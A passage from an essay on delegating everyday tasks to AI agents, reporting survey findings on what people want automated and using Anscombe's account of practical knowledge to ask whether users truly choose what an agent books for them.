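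### What people want to keep

*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults about 45 tasks in nine areas of life. Each participant judged one task from each area, which gave 2,601 judgements. Participants rated how much of each task they would want an AI system to do if it could do all of it, from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

Travel came first, with an average of 2.40, just ahead of communication at 2.37. Mental health and emotional support came last at 1.51. Even for travel, people wanted to hand over the entire task in only 21.1% of judgements, and the median amount they were willing to pay for a single travel task was only $5.

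People who worried that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling wanted to delegate slightly less. The difference between those "not at all worried" and those "extremely worried" was about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, other things being equal. Trust had a stronger link, and people who trusted the system completely scored about 1.9 points higher than those who didn't trust it at all. The survey can't show causation, but reluctance to delegate seems to have more to do with distrust than with a wish to keep the pleasure of the task.

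Wheeler and colleagues also read people's descriptions of how the system should work. They emphasise a wish for "bounded autonomy", in which the system does much of the work and a person keeps the final say, but only 8.8% of the usable answers explicitly kept review, approval or a veto for the user. One participant, for example, wanted the system to find appointment times but ask before confirming any. In 48.0% of the usable answers, people asked the system to carry out the task or produce the result itself. The question didn't ask about approval directly, so people who didn't mention it may have taken it for granted or may not have cared.

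The respondents knew AI well and were judging hypothetical systems. Köbis and colleagues instead asked people who had just delegated a task, and 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future. The task was reporting die rolls, which people don't do for fulfilment, so they may sometimes keep a job only because delegating it is more trouble.

### Getting what one wanted without doing it

Suppose the system books the hotel the user would have picked after an evening of searching. The user can't name anything they have lost, but it still seems wrong to say that they chose the hotel. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's account of intention helps explain why.

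Anscombe held that people have a special kind of knowledge of what they are doing on purpose, which she called practical knowledge. Zhang and Varshney's *Conceptualizing Agency* sets out three conditions for it. A person acts intentionally only if they know that they are doing the thing, know this without observing themselves, and don't need observation to explain why they are doing it. In their example, a man draws a robot and has an AI tool add the arm. He can say at once why he drew the smile as he did, but he can explain the shading on the arm only by saying that the AI rendered it that way.

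Similarly, a user who is asked why they are spending money can answer immediately that they are booking a holiday. If asked why they chose this hotel, they have to look at the confirmation email and guess. If asked why they joined a discount club, they say they didn't know they had, which for Anscombe means that they didn't do it intentionally. The user therefore booked a holiday intentionally, but not this hotel, however much they like it. This makes the reversal claim more precise. The less a user can explain without checking what the system did, the less of the action is theirs in Anscombe's sense.

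With a human travel agent, the user would know just as little about why the agent chose the hotel. Zhang and Varshney accept this, but argue that people can share an intention. A sailor who hauls a rope without knowing the captain's plan still acts intentionally, because the captain knows the plan and the sailor can defer to the captain. Zhang and Varshney hold that nobody can defer to an AI system in this way, because it isn't conscious and doesn't understand a common purpose.

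This second argument is less convincing for shopping. A customer who leaves everything to a human travel agent isn't much like a member of a crew, and most people wouldn't say that the customer chose the hotel. Whether the agent is conscious seems to make little difference here. Consciousness may matter more in work that people value doing together, such as putting on a play, another of Zhang and Varshney's examples.

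Practical knowledge also isn't worth having about everything. Hardly anyone needs to know, in Anscombe's sense, why their electricity payment went out on Tuesday. A user who wants the hotel to be their own choice could ask the system for a few options, with the reasons for each, and pick one. They could explain that choice without opening the email, but not why the system left other hotels off the list.
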